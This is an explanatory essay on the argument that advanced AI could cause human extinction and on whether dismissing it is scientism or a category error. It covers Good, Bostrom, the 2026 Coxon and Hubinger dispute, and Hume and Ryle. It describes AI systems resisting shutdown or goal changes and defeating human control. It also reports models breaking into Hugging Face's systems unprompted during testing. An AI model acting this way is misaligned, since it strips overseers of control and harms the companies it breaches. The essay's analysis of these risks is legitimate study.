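# Dismissing the Risk of AI Catastrophe: Scientism, Category Error and What Counts as Evidence

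## What is the argument for AI catastrophe, and how do people dismiss it?

The risk of AI catastrophe is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers call any risk on that scale an existential risk. Stories about it are old. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into use, factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity. The argument that this could really happen is more recent, and for most of its history only a few mathematicians, philosophers and programmers took an interest in it. By 2026, a Nobel laureate and the head of the leading maker of AI chips were disputing it in television interviews.

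Some people who reject the argument examine its steps and find one or more of them weak. Others decline to examine the steps because they consider the whole subject a confusion, an untestable story or a faith. Some defenders of the argument call that refusal scientism, meaning an exaggerated view of science as the only source of knowledge. Whether those defenders are right depends on what the argument is and on why a given person won't examine it.

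### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The modern argument begins with the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

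Good opens his essay by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, and he spends most of it on memory, information retrieval and how groups of brain cells might represent meaning. He raises the danger only in the proviso about docility, which later writers made the centre of the subject.

The reasoning also has a gap. Good's premises allow for an explosion but don't guarantee one, because even if a machine could design a better machine, the next improvement may be harder to find than the last. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, capability grows more than a hundredfold in fifty generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, capability levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point.

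The singularity hypothesis is the forecast that AI systems able to improve AI will bring a period of accelerating progress that carries them far beyond human ability. The philosopher David Thorstad, among others, thinks its defenders have offered far too little evidence for so strong a claim.

### The argument in six premises

Writers break the risk argument into steps in different ways. This version keeps Good's reasoning and adds steps from later writers, especially the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to explain how a very capable machine could cause a disaster.

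1. People will build AI systems that can do AI research at least as well as human researchers.
2. Those systems will bring a period of accelerating progress that carries AI far beyond human ability (the singularity hypothesis).
3. Any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so great ability does not guarantee concern for people (orthogonality).
4. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gather resources and to avoid shutdown (instrumental convergence).
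5. Developers do not know how to ensure that a system far more capable than they are has goals that people can live with, and they may build one before they find out.
6. A system far beyond human ability, with goals that conflict with human survival, could defeat human attempts to stop it.

The conclusion is that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Hardly anyone denies that this is possible, but possibility alone is no reason to act. People disagree about whether the probability is high enough to matter.

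Orthogonality means that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, though people often mistake it for a claim that clever machines will be wicked. "Intelligence" here means skill at finding means to an end, and "goal" means the outcome that a system's choices steer towards, whether or not the system feels anything. A programmer can make a strong chess engine equally good at losing by reversing the sign of its scoring function, without changing the search that looks ahead through the moves.

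Bostrom's best-known illustration is the paper clip maximiser. As the writer Mark O'Connell retells it in The Irish Times, a stationery company instructs a superintelligent AI to maximise its output of paper clips, and the machine ends up turning all available matter, including living things, into paper clips or the facilities to make them. It converts people because they are made of usable material, not out of malice.

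According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. If so, we can't assume that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also be wise enough to spare it. Some philosophers disagree, because they think that anyone who fully understands what is good will be moved to pursue it. Even someone who accepts the thesis may doubt that it reveals much about real systems, because their goals depend on how engineers train them and some goals may be more likely than others.

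Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different final goals to lead to similar behaviour. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps with something else. For example, a system whose final goal is to prove as many theorems as possible will prove more of them with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire computers. It will prove none after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, and a similar reason to stop anyone from rewriting its goal. A system whose final goal is to make paper clips or company profits has the same reasons to do these things.

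But a system may have a reason to do something and still not do it. A system whose goal is to prove one particular theorem and then stop gains little from a second data centre. A system that does not plan ahead will not act on such reasons, and one that also aims to obey its operators has a competing reason. The strength of the convergence depends on how open-ended the goals of real systems turn out to be.

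The six premises are different kinds of claims, and different things would count for or against them. The claims that AI will come to do AI research and that progress will then run away are forecasts about a technology. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are general claims about agents, which their defenders reach largely by reasoning. The claim that nobody knows how to control a superhuman system describes the current state of engineering, and it would become false if an engineer produced a method that works. A demand for experimental proof of the whole argument is therefore inappropriate for some of its premises.

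The argument's structure also shows how a fair-minded reader can end up far from alarmed. The probability that all six premises hold is the product of the probabilities the reader gives each one, assuming the earlier ones are true. A reader who gives each premise 80 per cent arrives at about 26 per cent for all six, and one who gives each 50 per cent arrives at about 1.6 per cent. Neither has dismissed the argument, since both assessed every premise.

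### Routes that need no runaway machine

The product above covers only one path to disaster. Another is misuse, where a person or state with hostile aims uses an AI system as a tool, and the system needs no aims of its own. A sceptical 2026 essay in Prospect calls the "existential risk" story a distraction, but it lists among the real dangers that malign actors could use AI to disrupt essential internet resources or even to help make biological weapons, though this last use could be hard in practice. A disaster could also start by accident, without any hostile aims, through an error in an AI system that controls a power grid or feeds data to a missile-warning network.

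Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a September 2026 essay that an AI need only surpass enough human abilities, not all of them, to become very useful or very dangerous. CBS News quoted the essay in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), which also recalled a small example from that July. Models that nobody supposes were ultraintelligent broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to, while OpenAI was testing them in an isolated environment.

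Most misuse and most accidents would fall far short of extinction. People who study existential risk worry most about an engineered pandemic. Still, a critic of the singularity hypothesis who shows that runaway self-improvement is a fantasy has refuted Good's argument without reducing the danger from an AI-assisted weapon. Conversely, a successful hack by a present-day model is poor evidence that an intelligence explosion is coming.

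### Four attitudes and six grounds

Someone who hears the argument for AI catastrophe can respond in four ways. The first is to accept it, which does not require believing that disaster is likely. Many who accept it think a chance of one in ten or one in a hundred is enough to worry about. The second is to weigh the argument and find it weak, usually by naming the step that fails. The third is to suspend judgement, on the view that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The fourth is to dismiss the argument without considering it.

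The last three are easy to confuse because each can leave a person unconcerned. One way to tell them apart is to ask which premise the person rejects and what would change their mind. Someone who finds the argument weak can answer both questions. Someone who suspends judgement can answer at least the second, but cannot consistently claim that nothing will happen. "Nobody knows" does not imply "there is nothing to worry about", though people often infer one from the other. Someone who dismisses the argument thinks neither question deserves an answer.

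It can be reasonable to reject an argument without finding its specific flaw. A physicist who is sent a design for a perpetual-motion machine doesn't have to find the faulty gear, because the conservation of energy rules out every such design. A dismissal of this kind needs a reason that applies whatever the details of the case. People who dismiss the argument for AI catastrophe have offered six reasons, listed here from the most sweeping to the least.

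1. It is meaningless: the argument ascribes to machines aims or a superiority that things of that kind can neither have nor lack, so there is nothing in it to be true or false.
2. It is untestable: no possible observation would count against it, so it lies outside science.
3. It is a faith: its adherents believe it without support from reasoning or observation, as others believe in a day of judgement.
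4. It is under-supported: the claim makes sense, but nobody has produced evidence in proportion to its size.
5. It is about an unforecastable future: nobody can put a meaningful probability on what a technology will do before the technology exists.
6. It is not worth acting on: even if the risk is real, it is too uncertain or too remote to compete with the harm that AI already does.

The grounds for dismissal are ordered by how much of the argument each would leave intact, from least to most. No evidence can help the argument if it is meaningless, but later evidence might if it is only under-supported. A person who thinks it isn't worth acting on may agree with every premise and still prefer to spend the money on something else.

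Some grounds for dismissal contradict each other, although critics often use them together. Someone who holds that no observation could bear on the argument cannot consistently hold that the observations so far count against it. Critics normally have to weigh an argument to find that it lacks support. The charge becomes a dismissal when they set a standard of evidence and then decline to look at what anyone offers to meet it.

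### The quarrel of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He posted on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post received more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026).

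The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at above 10 per cent. CBS News also quoted him as saying that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), pointed out that the figure was Hubinger's personal view and not Anthropic's, and that he rated the risk from present models as low. Coxon also distinguished present systems from future ones. According to International Business Times, in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026), he told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", and that he feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, as in the intelligence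 explosion Good described sixty years earlier.

Hubinger's statement about planning deserves more trust than his estimate of the probability of human extinction. As head of the relevant team, he is well placed to know whether a leading company has a plan for controlling superhuman systems, and his answer bears directly on the fifth premise. But nobody has a track record at estimating the probability of extinction. On 9 September the BBC's *Newsnight* put the number to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* (NDTV, 2026) reports that he said 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that it would be very foolish to assume a figure as low as 1 per cent, and that nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate.

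Prospect's essayist remarked that none of this was new, and treated the posts as perhaps a last straw after a period of growing unease. The summer's hacks had added to that unease, as had an open letter in July in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace the automation of AI development.

Much of the hostile comment attacked the people who believed the premises without addressing the premises themselves. O'Connell wrote that he did not "buy" the danger any more than he had ten years earlier. (He attributed the 10 per cent figure to Coxon, though other reports attribute it to Hubinger.) In his view, talk of apocalypse feeds a cycle of hype that attracts investors, since a product powerful enough to end the world must also be powerful enough to make them rich. The essay in Prospect also criticises the framing without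 addressing the numbers. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy specialist at University College London, who thinks it is foolish to build regulation around a "future fantasy".

The hype theory fits Coxon badly, because he told Axios that he had left before any of his shares in Anthropic vested. Motives matter when testimony is the only evidence, but they don't affect how strong the argument's premises are. Stilgoe worries instead about where regulators put their effort, and that concern applies even if every worried researcher is sincere.

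Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the processors that AI companies use, was blunter, telling CBS News that there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending in 2030, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia CEO says there's '0% chance' that world will end in 2030* (2026). This contradicts Coxon's end-of-decade warning more directly than it does Hubinger's estimate, which extends about six years further. In October, Huang criticized Hinton's figure on *The Ezra Klein Show*, saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Geo News reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

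Hinton answered that Huang had a commercial interest in fast development, and that nobody could accurately calculate the risk from a technology that had never existed before. He was right on the second point, but it counts against his own 10 per cent as much as against Huang's zero. Huang's forecast had no more science behind it than the one he was attacking.

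## Is it scientism to dismiss the argument for lack of scientific evidence?

When Jensen Huang complained that Geoffrey Hinton's 10 per cent estimate was not scientific, he assumed that an unscientific estimate deserves little attention. Some defenders of the risk argument call that assumption scientism. Almost everyone uses the word as an insult, but the charge succeeds only if the sceptic holds a view that the word describes and that view is mistaken.

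### What the word means

Philosophers use "scientism" for several views of different strength. Tom Sorell, in his book *Scientism* (1991), defined it as the belief that science, especially natural science, is by far the most valuable part of human learning. A person can believe this without rejecting other kinds of learning. Mikael Stenmark, in a 1997 paper, separated claims about knowledge and belief from claims about what exists and how to live. In one version he described, we can know only what science can discover, and in another, we are entitled to believe only what science can justify. The version about belief matters more here, because risk researchers claim that it is reasonable to think the chance of an AI catastrophe is substantial, and few claim to know that one will happen.

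Rik Peels, who mapped these views in 2018, also distinguishes them by scope. Some people apply scientism only within universities, claiming that the methods of natural science should replace those of other subjects. Others apply it to all of life, including everyday memory, testimony and common sense. In 2017, Moti Mizrahi supplied the labels "strong" scientism, for the view that scientific knowledge is the only knowledge, and "weak" scientism, for the view that it is merely the best knowledge.

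Susan Haack describes scientism as more an attitude than a doctrine, with too much deference to science and too little sense of its limits. The signs in her "Six Signs of Scientism" (2012) include using "scientific" as a general term of praise, fussing over the border between science and pseudoscience, and looking down on other kinds of inquiry. Another is borrowing the technical language and trappings of science where they serve no purpose, which believers in a risk can do as easily as sceptics.

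The standard objection to the strong version, that only science can justify a belief, is that it refutes itself. No experiment or survey has established this rule, so it is unjustified by its own standard. One way out is to treat the rule as an attitude, which a person can adopt without proving it. Van Fraassen, in *Against Transcendental Empiricism*, argues against empiricism as a dogma and looks for an alternative in attitudes, with science as the ideal. But a sceptic who takes this way out has only stated how they prefer to think, and has given nobody else a reason to think the same way.

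Peels also objects that science itself depends on sources that are not science. A chemist trusts her eyes to read the thermometer, and then trusts her memory and a colleague's word. If those sources justified nothing, the experiment would justify nothing either. Neither objection refutes weak scientism, which accepts other sources but ranks them below science.

Steven Pinker went further and accepted the label. In "Science Is Not Your Enemy", published in *The New Republic* in 2013, he called "scientism" a "boo-word" with no clear doctrine behind it, then gave it a favourable meaning. He used it for the ideals that people can understand the world and that finding things out is hard enough to need safeguards such as open debate and blind trials. Pinker doubts the risk argument on other grounds, but neither ideal would stop anyone from examining it.

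### The charge, step by step

No philosopher seems to have published a standard version of the charge of scientism against AI sceptics. People make it in passing, and the closest thing to a full statement is a parable about empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) imagines a spokesperson for a company called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated who tells people to ignore elaborate theoretical predictions, because everyone who invested so far got back 144 per cent of their money after two years. A character called the Epistemologist objects that empiricism doesn't work like that, since the spokesperson is also relying on an assumption.

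The arithmetic supports the Epistemologist. If the fund earns nothing and pays each round of investors from the deposits of the next, every round must be 1.44 times the size of the last. After twenty rounds, or forty years, a round must be nearly 1,500 times the size of the first. That is reason enough to expect a collapse before one happens. The AI counterpart is a sceptic who points out that no model has yet killed everyone and refuses to consider any theory about why a later one might.

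Yudkowsky is attacking a misuse of empiricism, and the parable does not amount to an argument about scientism in general. Putting it together with the looser remarks gives something like this:

1. The person who dismisses the risk argument counts only scientific evidence.
2. Counting only scientific evidence is scientism.
3. Scientism is false.
4. So the dismissal fails.

This is a reconstruction, and people who use the word "scientism" may not accept every line. The last step claims too much. If the first three lines are true, they remove one reason for dismissing the argument, but they don't support the six premises, and the sceptic may have other reasons. The parable has a similar limit. We trust the gloomy prediction about the fund because we know how such funds work and have watched many of them fail, whereas nobody has watched a superhuman machine do anything.

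### Who holds the rule?

Most critics who complain about the evidence are weighing it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* grants a superintelligence for the sake of argument, then lists checkpoints on the path from there to extinction that would show when the risk deserved more priority. It has not excluded anything, because it states in advance what would be worrying. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* judges the evidence of a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental tasks) to be weak, calling it "flimsy", but also describes the worried researchers as well-meaning experts. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making AGI the sole focus.

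A sceptical reply to *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sounds harsher. The reply finds "little to no evidence" that AGI is possible soon, because current language models lack abilities that an AGI would need. It argues that progress with these models is therefore not progress towards AGI, or good evidence that AGI is possible soon. This may well be wrong, but scientists routinely make claims like this about what evidence is relevant, and a defender of the argument can answer it by showing that models are gaining the missing abilities.

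Two critiques come close to an exclusion rule. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* recommends that we "dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores" when asking how much liberty governments should curtail to reduce the risk. Dejan Grba (2025) goes further in *Insidious Imaginaries*. He argues that nobody has a precise definition of intelligence to measure progress against, and that a unique event has no precedents for calibrating a prediction. In his view, these limits undermine most studies of existential risk from AI and leave them with no legitimate role in making policy.

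Yet both are talking about what governments should do. Grba is dismissive, but his dismissal isn't scientism. He almost certainly doesn't believe that only science counts, since he recommends existentialist philosophy as a sounder basis for understanding existential risk.

The second premise has the same flaw. A criminal court excludes most hearsay, but a juror who hears the rumour outside court may reasonably believe it. A drug regulator can refuse to license a medicine supported only by anecdotes, even while a doctor on its staff suspects that the medicine works. Institutions adopt such rules because some evidence is easy to fake or hard to check, and the rules don't imply any theory about the limits of knowledge. A sceptic who wants laws and grants to rest only on well-tested evidence may be asking for too much, but calling this scientism doesn't help to settle how much proof an action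 needs.

A rule requiring scientific support may also apply only to claims about what machines will do, and not to ethics, history or literature. Someone who follows such a rule isn't guilty of scientism in any of the senses above.

### An exchange about evidence

The fullest public argument on this point took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, written by someone who has reviewed papers for computer science conferences, opens with the complaint that recent predictions of early AGI share a "thorough lack of any evidence", and it describes three faults.

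One is arguing by story, and the author's examples are *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway progress published in 2025, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book includes a parable in which alchemists keep trying to make gold, although their king threatens death to anyone who fails. The author took gold to stand for a godlike AI, which nobody can make, and the king's threat to stand for the bankruptcy awaiting AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares meant gold to stand for alignment, and the king for an AI that kills everyone. The parable can't be evidence for either reading if it supports both.

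The author also distrusts forecasting models built for the occasion. When a city council debates a railway, supporters and opponents each produce a spreadsheet and adjust their guesses about passengers and jobs until they get the answer they wanted. The remaining fault is using evidence for one thing as evidence for another. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software. The author denies that progress in software shows progress elsewhere, because computers can check the answers to software tasks automatically.

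These are good criticisms, and none of them needs a special theory of evidence. The trouble starts with the word "evidence". In a clarification of 29 January 2026, the author said it meant what it means in evidence-based policy, as opposed to opinions, intuitions and anecdotes. The author added that results need not always be peer reviewed before publication, but should survive wider scrutiny and replication.

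One commenter, who agreed that people predicting early AGI often overrate their methods, asked for a neutral test of what counts as evidence. If the objection was that work like METR's had not gone through journals, the commenter replied, many findings published in journals had failed to replicate. The commenter also argued that METR's tasks stand in for the real thing, just as mice with a human disease do in medical research. The post's author largely agreed about journals, saying that review removes the worst papers but the real test is the criticism that comes afterwards. The author found METR's study interesting and thought other researchers should try to repeat it, but knew of nobody who had.

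By then their positions were close, but they still disagreed about evidence of middling quality, such as a suggestive study that nobody has yet repeated. The commenter wanted to give it some weight. The author would use it only to choose what to research next, and compared the commenter's view with creationism, arguing that if weak evidence counts, then the complexity of living things counts as evidence for a designer, and there is no limit to what we must take seriously.

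The comparison doesn't support a cut-off for what counts as evidence. Complexity is poor evidence for a designer because natural selection explains it at least as well, and we find that out by weighing the two explanations, without first having to exclude complexity as evidence. The author makes a stronger point in warning that an advocate can always find something to call evidence, which is a reason to be strict about how much weight each piece of evidence gets.

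The special meaning of "evidence" also misleads. Later in the thread the author conceded that some rigorous studies offer "meager evidence" of AI risks, which a reader of the opening line would not have guessed. The same special meaning affects how the author reads the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which measures based on limited evidence may prove useless, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. The author took this to mean that evidence isn't required. As the commenter pointed out, the passage compares limited evidence with stronger evidence and never recommends acting without any.

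Another participant proposed a rule of thumb for comparing charitable causes. If one is ten times more certain than another, divide the value of the less certain one by a hundred. The idea comes from the "optimiser's curse", which James Smith and Robert Winkler described in 2006. The option that looks best tends to disappoint, because errors in its favour helped it rank first. The usual correction moves every estimate towards the average for options of its kind, and moves noisier estimates further. If that average is zero and the true values and errors are normally distributed, the estimate should be multiplied by *T*/(*T* + *E*), where *T* is the variance of the true values and *E* is the variance of the error in the estimate.

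An error ten times as large makes *E* a hundred times as large. If both estimates are extremely noisy compared with *T*, their weights differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. If the better estimate has *E* equal to *T*, its weight is 1/2 and the other's is 1/101, a factor of about fifty. If the *worse* estimate has *E* equal to *T*, the weights are 0.99 and 0.5, a factor of only two. So uncertainty can justify a heavy discount or a light one, and a large enough benefit may still be substantial after either. The first commenter gave the example of a stock that might return anything from 0 to 10 per cent, which can be a better bet than one that will almost certainly return 1 or 2.

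None of this makes the author a believer in scientism. The rule is demanding, but it governs charitable money and "drastic actions", and the post even supports preparing for hypothetical AI threats as part of a country's general emergency readiness, which Finland already practises. The failings of academic science don't support the other side either. As another commenter observed, flaws in journals don't show that blogs and self-published reports are any better, and a referee would probably have made *AI 2027* state plainly that its inputs were its authors' judgements.

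The thread quickly moved away from AI, which offers a practical lesson. TFD (2026), in *Don't accuse your interlocutor of making arguments that aren’t rooted in evidence*, advises people to say that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, or that the theory is wrong. Saying that there is no evidence starts a quarrel about the word "evidence".

### Hume's case for experience

A sceptic can appeal to a better principle than scientism, which is David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that we learn what causes what only from experience. Nobody could work out by thought alone that gunpowder explodes. Several premises of the risk argument are claims about cause and effect, such as that automated AI researchers will produce runaway progress, or that a superhuman system could defeat every attempt to stop it. Nobody has any experience of such systems. Hume also warned people planning their affairs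 not to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning.

The charge of scientism does not apply to this position, because Hume's rule accepts ordinary experience, such as a cook's or a sailor's, as well as laboratory results. The rule also explains why a clever argument can feel convincing and still deserve little trust.

But the principle doesn't favour the view that AI is safe, because without experience of superhuman machines we can't know whether they would be harmless or lethal. The economist Tyler Cowen, who drew a similar lesson from history in 2023, accepted this when he wrote that every future we can imagine for AI is a distant possibility. Hume also showed that past experience gives no logical guarantee about the future, so the sceptic can't rely on the fact that machines have not wiped anyone out so far. A Humean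 should therefore be unsure about the risk, rather than put it at zero as Huang does.

Hume qualifies his warning about long chains of reasoning in a way that supports the other side. He says that when we reason about general subjects, our speculations can hardly be too fine, provided they are sound. Orthogonality is a general claim of this kind, and it owes something to Hume's view that reason alone does not determine what anyone wants. So a consistent follower of Hume might accept the third premise without empirical evidence and still refuse to estimate the probability of a takeover.

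Bird (2021) argues in *Against Empiricism* that an empiricist should be an outright sceptic about science, and that scientific practice seems inconsistent with empiricism anyway. His view is controversial, and he says himself that most philosophers of science are empiricists, at least implicitly. But it points to a real danger for the AI sceptic, because a rule that excludes every inference beyond experience might also exclude the inference that electrons exist.

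People who take the need for experience seriously have drawn different conclusions from it. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic agreed that it is very hard to predict the safety of future systems by reasoning alone, and concluded that researchers should study the most capable models they can get. Anthropic builds such models, so this conclusion also suits its interests.

### Scepticism as science denial

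Other defenders of the risk argument make nearly the opposite accusation. Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares doubters with people who deny climate change. Adapting an account of climate denial, he defines "AI risk denial" as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that goes against the scientific consensus. He notes that tobacco and oil companies played down the harm from their products, and suspects similar motives in the AI industry. He considers climate change the milder problem, likening a sudden leap to superintelligence to 100 degrees of warming in a week.

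It is hard to accuse someone of both scientism and denying a scientific consensus over the same claim, because that amounts to saying that the person trusts science both too much and too little. If there is a scientific consensus that AI threatens human survival, a defender of the argument can point a sceptic who demands science to that consensus, and doesn't need to complain of scientism. If there is no consensus, the sceptic can't be denying it. A defender could, however, make the two charges against different people or about different premises.

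Yampolskiy partly recognizes the problem. He reserves "pure denialism" for people who reject the risks of existing systems, and accepts that "skepticism" is a fairer word for doubts about superintelligence, where the evidence is weaker. He concedes that future systems don't exist and so "are not subject to empirical testing for safety". This undermines most of the comparison with climate change, where scientists have long temperature records and well-tested physics.

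His evidence of a consensus is also weak. It consists mainly of open letters with thousands of signatures, new research centres and industry coalitions. These show that many people think safety deserves money and effort, but they aren't research findings. Elsewhere in the paper he says that most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical, which is why the field of AI safety developed outside universities. He replies that facts are not subject to a vote, and that most scientists once rejected continental drift. That may be right, but then a consensus can't support his own position either.

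Yampolskiy has a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on any consensus. He thinks that the makers of a product should have to show it is safe, as with other products. A sceptic who sells AI systems then owes evidence too, whatever the state of the science. (He also discloses that, as a safety researcher, he stands to gain if the field flourishes.)

### Speculation in a lab coat

Critics of existential risk research argue that it is those who believe in the risk who overvalue science, because they present guesses as science. Grba writes of a "veneer of scientific rigor and rationality" that gives the technology industry an authority it hasn't earned. He reports a criticism by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who themselves study existential risk, that expected value is hard to apply where nobody has good information about the probabilities. Expected value is the worth of an outcome multiplied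 by its probability, so a result based on a made-up probability is unreliable, however precise it looks.

This criticism closely matches Haack's sign about borrowed trappings, and it is fair to some of the arithmetic in this debate. Multiplying guesses for the six premises gives an answer no better grounded than the guesses. The multiplication is still useful because it shows what the guesses imply and which of them matters most. It passes guesswork off as measurement only when someone quotes the product as if they had measured it.

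Grba also reports the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci's complaint that Nick Bostrom uses imaginary technologies as a pretext for reviving a kind of metaphysics that science replaced centuries ago. It is hard to accuse Pigliucci of scientism, since he co-edited a book on its problems. His complaint has force against anyone who tries to determine by pure reasoning what a particular machine will do, but much less against orthogonality, which is a philosophical claim.

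Much of *Insidious Imaginaries* is about who funds the research, how few of the researchers come from poor countries, and a racist email Bostrom wrote in 1996. Some of this is damning about the people involved and a reason to check their work carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the argument's premises are true.

### What would make each charge stick

A sceptic is guilty of scientism only if they refuse to consider any argument, whatever its subject, that isn't scientific, and mean this as a rule about what to believe. The third premise is a convenient test because its supporters rely mainly on reasoning. A sceptic who replies that goals and intelligence are linked in real minds, and explains how, is engaging with that reasoning, but one who only asks for an experiment is not, and would have to reject a proof in logic for the same reason.

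Huang's estimate of zero shows a double standard rather than scientism, because a consistent believer in scientism would have had no figure to set against Hinton's. A double standard is probably the more common fault, and it is much easier to prove.

A person can fairly be accused of science denial only if they reject a finding that researchers have tested and that specialists outside the community worried about AI catastrophe accept. Given what happened to Hugging Face, the accusation could hold against someone who insisted that no AI system had ever broken into a company's computers without instructions, but there is no comparable finding about human extinction.

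Speculation is dressed up when readers can't tell where the numbers came from. Nobody could mistake Evan Hubinger's personal estimate of 10 per cent for a measurement. But readers of a forecasting model can come away believing that its result came from calculation alone, even when its inputs are guesses no better than his.

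## Is it a category error to say that a machine could turn against people?

A critic who calls the risk argument a category error doesn't have to ask for evidence. Nobody needs to look in the bedroom to find out whether Saturday is in bed. If "the machine wants to kill us" is a sentence of the same sort, no observation could make it more likely or less likely, and a sceptic can refuse to discuss it without being guilty of scientism. But the critic then has a lot to prove. It isn't enough that present machines want nothing, because the sentence has to be defective whatever machines people go on to build. (Whether "more intelligent than humans" means anything definite is a separate complaint.)

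### The visitor who couldn't find the university

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake". In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he illustrated it with a foreigner who is shown the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices of Oxford or Cambridge and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects another building, but the university is the way the places he has already seen are organised. A child makes the same mistake if she watches the battalions and squadrons of a division march past and then asks when the division is coming.

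Some people make category mistakes because they haven't learned to use a word. Ryle was more interested in those who use the word correctly every day and go wrong only when they theorise about it. His main target was a picture of the mind that he traced to Descartes, in which each person has a body that everyone can see and a mind that nobody else can. On this view, verbs such as "hope" and "intend" name secret events in the hidden part. Ryle called this the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine. If it were true, he argued, no onlooker could be sure of describing another person's mind correctly. Yet teachers and magistrates describe other people's minds all the time, and they know how to correct their mistakes.

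For Ryle, a category mistake is nonsense and so neither true nor false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains. Ofra Magidor reports in the encyclopedia's *Category Mistakes* that nobody has found a satisfactory definition. The dictionary definition, giving a thing a quality that properly belongs only to things of another category, also covers ordinary falsehoods such as "two is odd", since only odd numbers are odd. Many philosophers and linguists still think category mistakes are meaningless. Others think they have a meaning but no truth value, or are too obviously false to be worth saying. W. V. O. Quine dismissed the charge of meaninglessness as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

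On another account, which Magidor discusses at length, category mistakes sound odd because a presupposition fails. "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke. In the same way, "the number two is green" presupposes that the number two has a colour, which it doesn't. The denial, "the number two isn't green", has the same presupposition and sounds just as odd.

Magidor argues that these presuppositions are narrower than they look. Polynomials, like numbers, can be prime or composite, and once a mathematician has explained this, calling a polynomial prime doesn't sound odd. The word requires only something that has factors or lacks them, and facts about polynomials settle whether they qualify. She also gives the example of "the priest is pregnant", which sounds like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, but not to those who know that some churches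 ordain women. So a sentence can sound absurd because of what the listener assumes, even when it could be true.

### Andreessen's toaster

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the browser company Netscape, called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argued that AI is mathematics, code and computers, which people build, own and control, and that it did not evolve to fight for survival as animals did. An AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", he wrote, and it will no more come alive than your toaster will.

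His argument seems to be this:

1. Only living things can have goals.
2. Nothing can decide to kill humanity unless it has goals.
3. AI is not alive and never will be.
4. So AI cannot decide to kill humanity.

Andreessen's conclusion follows from his premises, but "category error" is an odd name for the mistake he describes. He says that AI doesn't have goals, and if it made no sense to ask whether AI has goals, it would make no sense to deny it either. He also asks his opponents for a testable hypothesis, which nobody would request for a category mistake such as "Saturday is in bed." He could side with the philosophers who count category mistakes as falsehoods, and say that a machine with goals is impossible. That would be consistent, but he would then need to show that it is impossible for any machine, and his argument would depend entirely on his first premise.

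The other two premises are fairly safe. Programs are not alive in any ordinary sense, and deciding to kill people means adopting their deaths as an end or a means. The first premise is the weakest. Andreessen supports it only by mentioning evolution. Evolution explains how animals came to have goals, but this does not show that nothing else could produce them, just as the evolution of flight in animals does not show that aircraft cannot fly.

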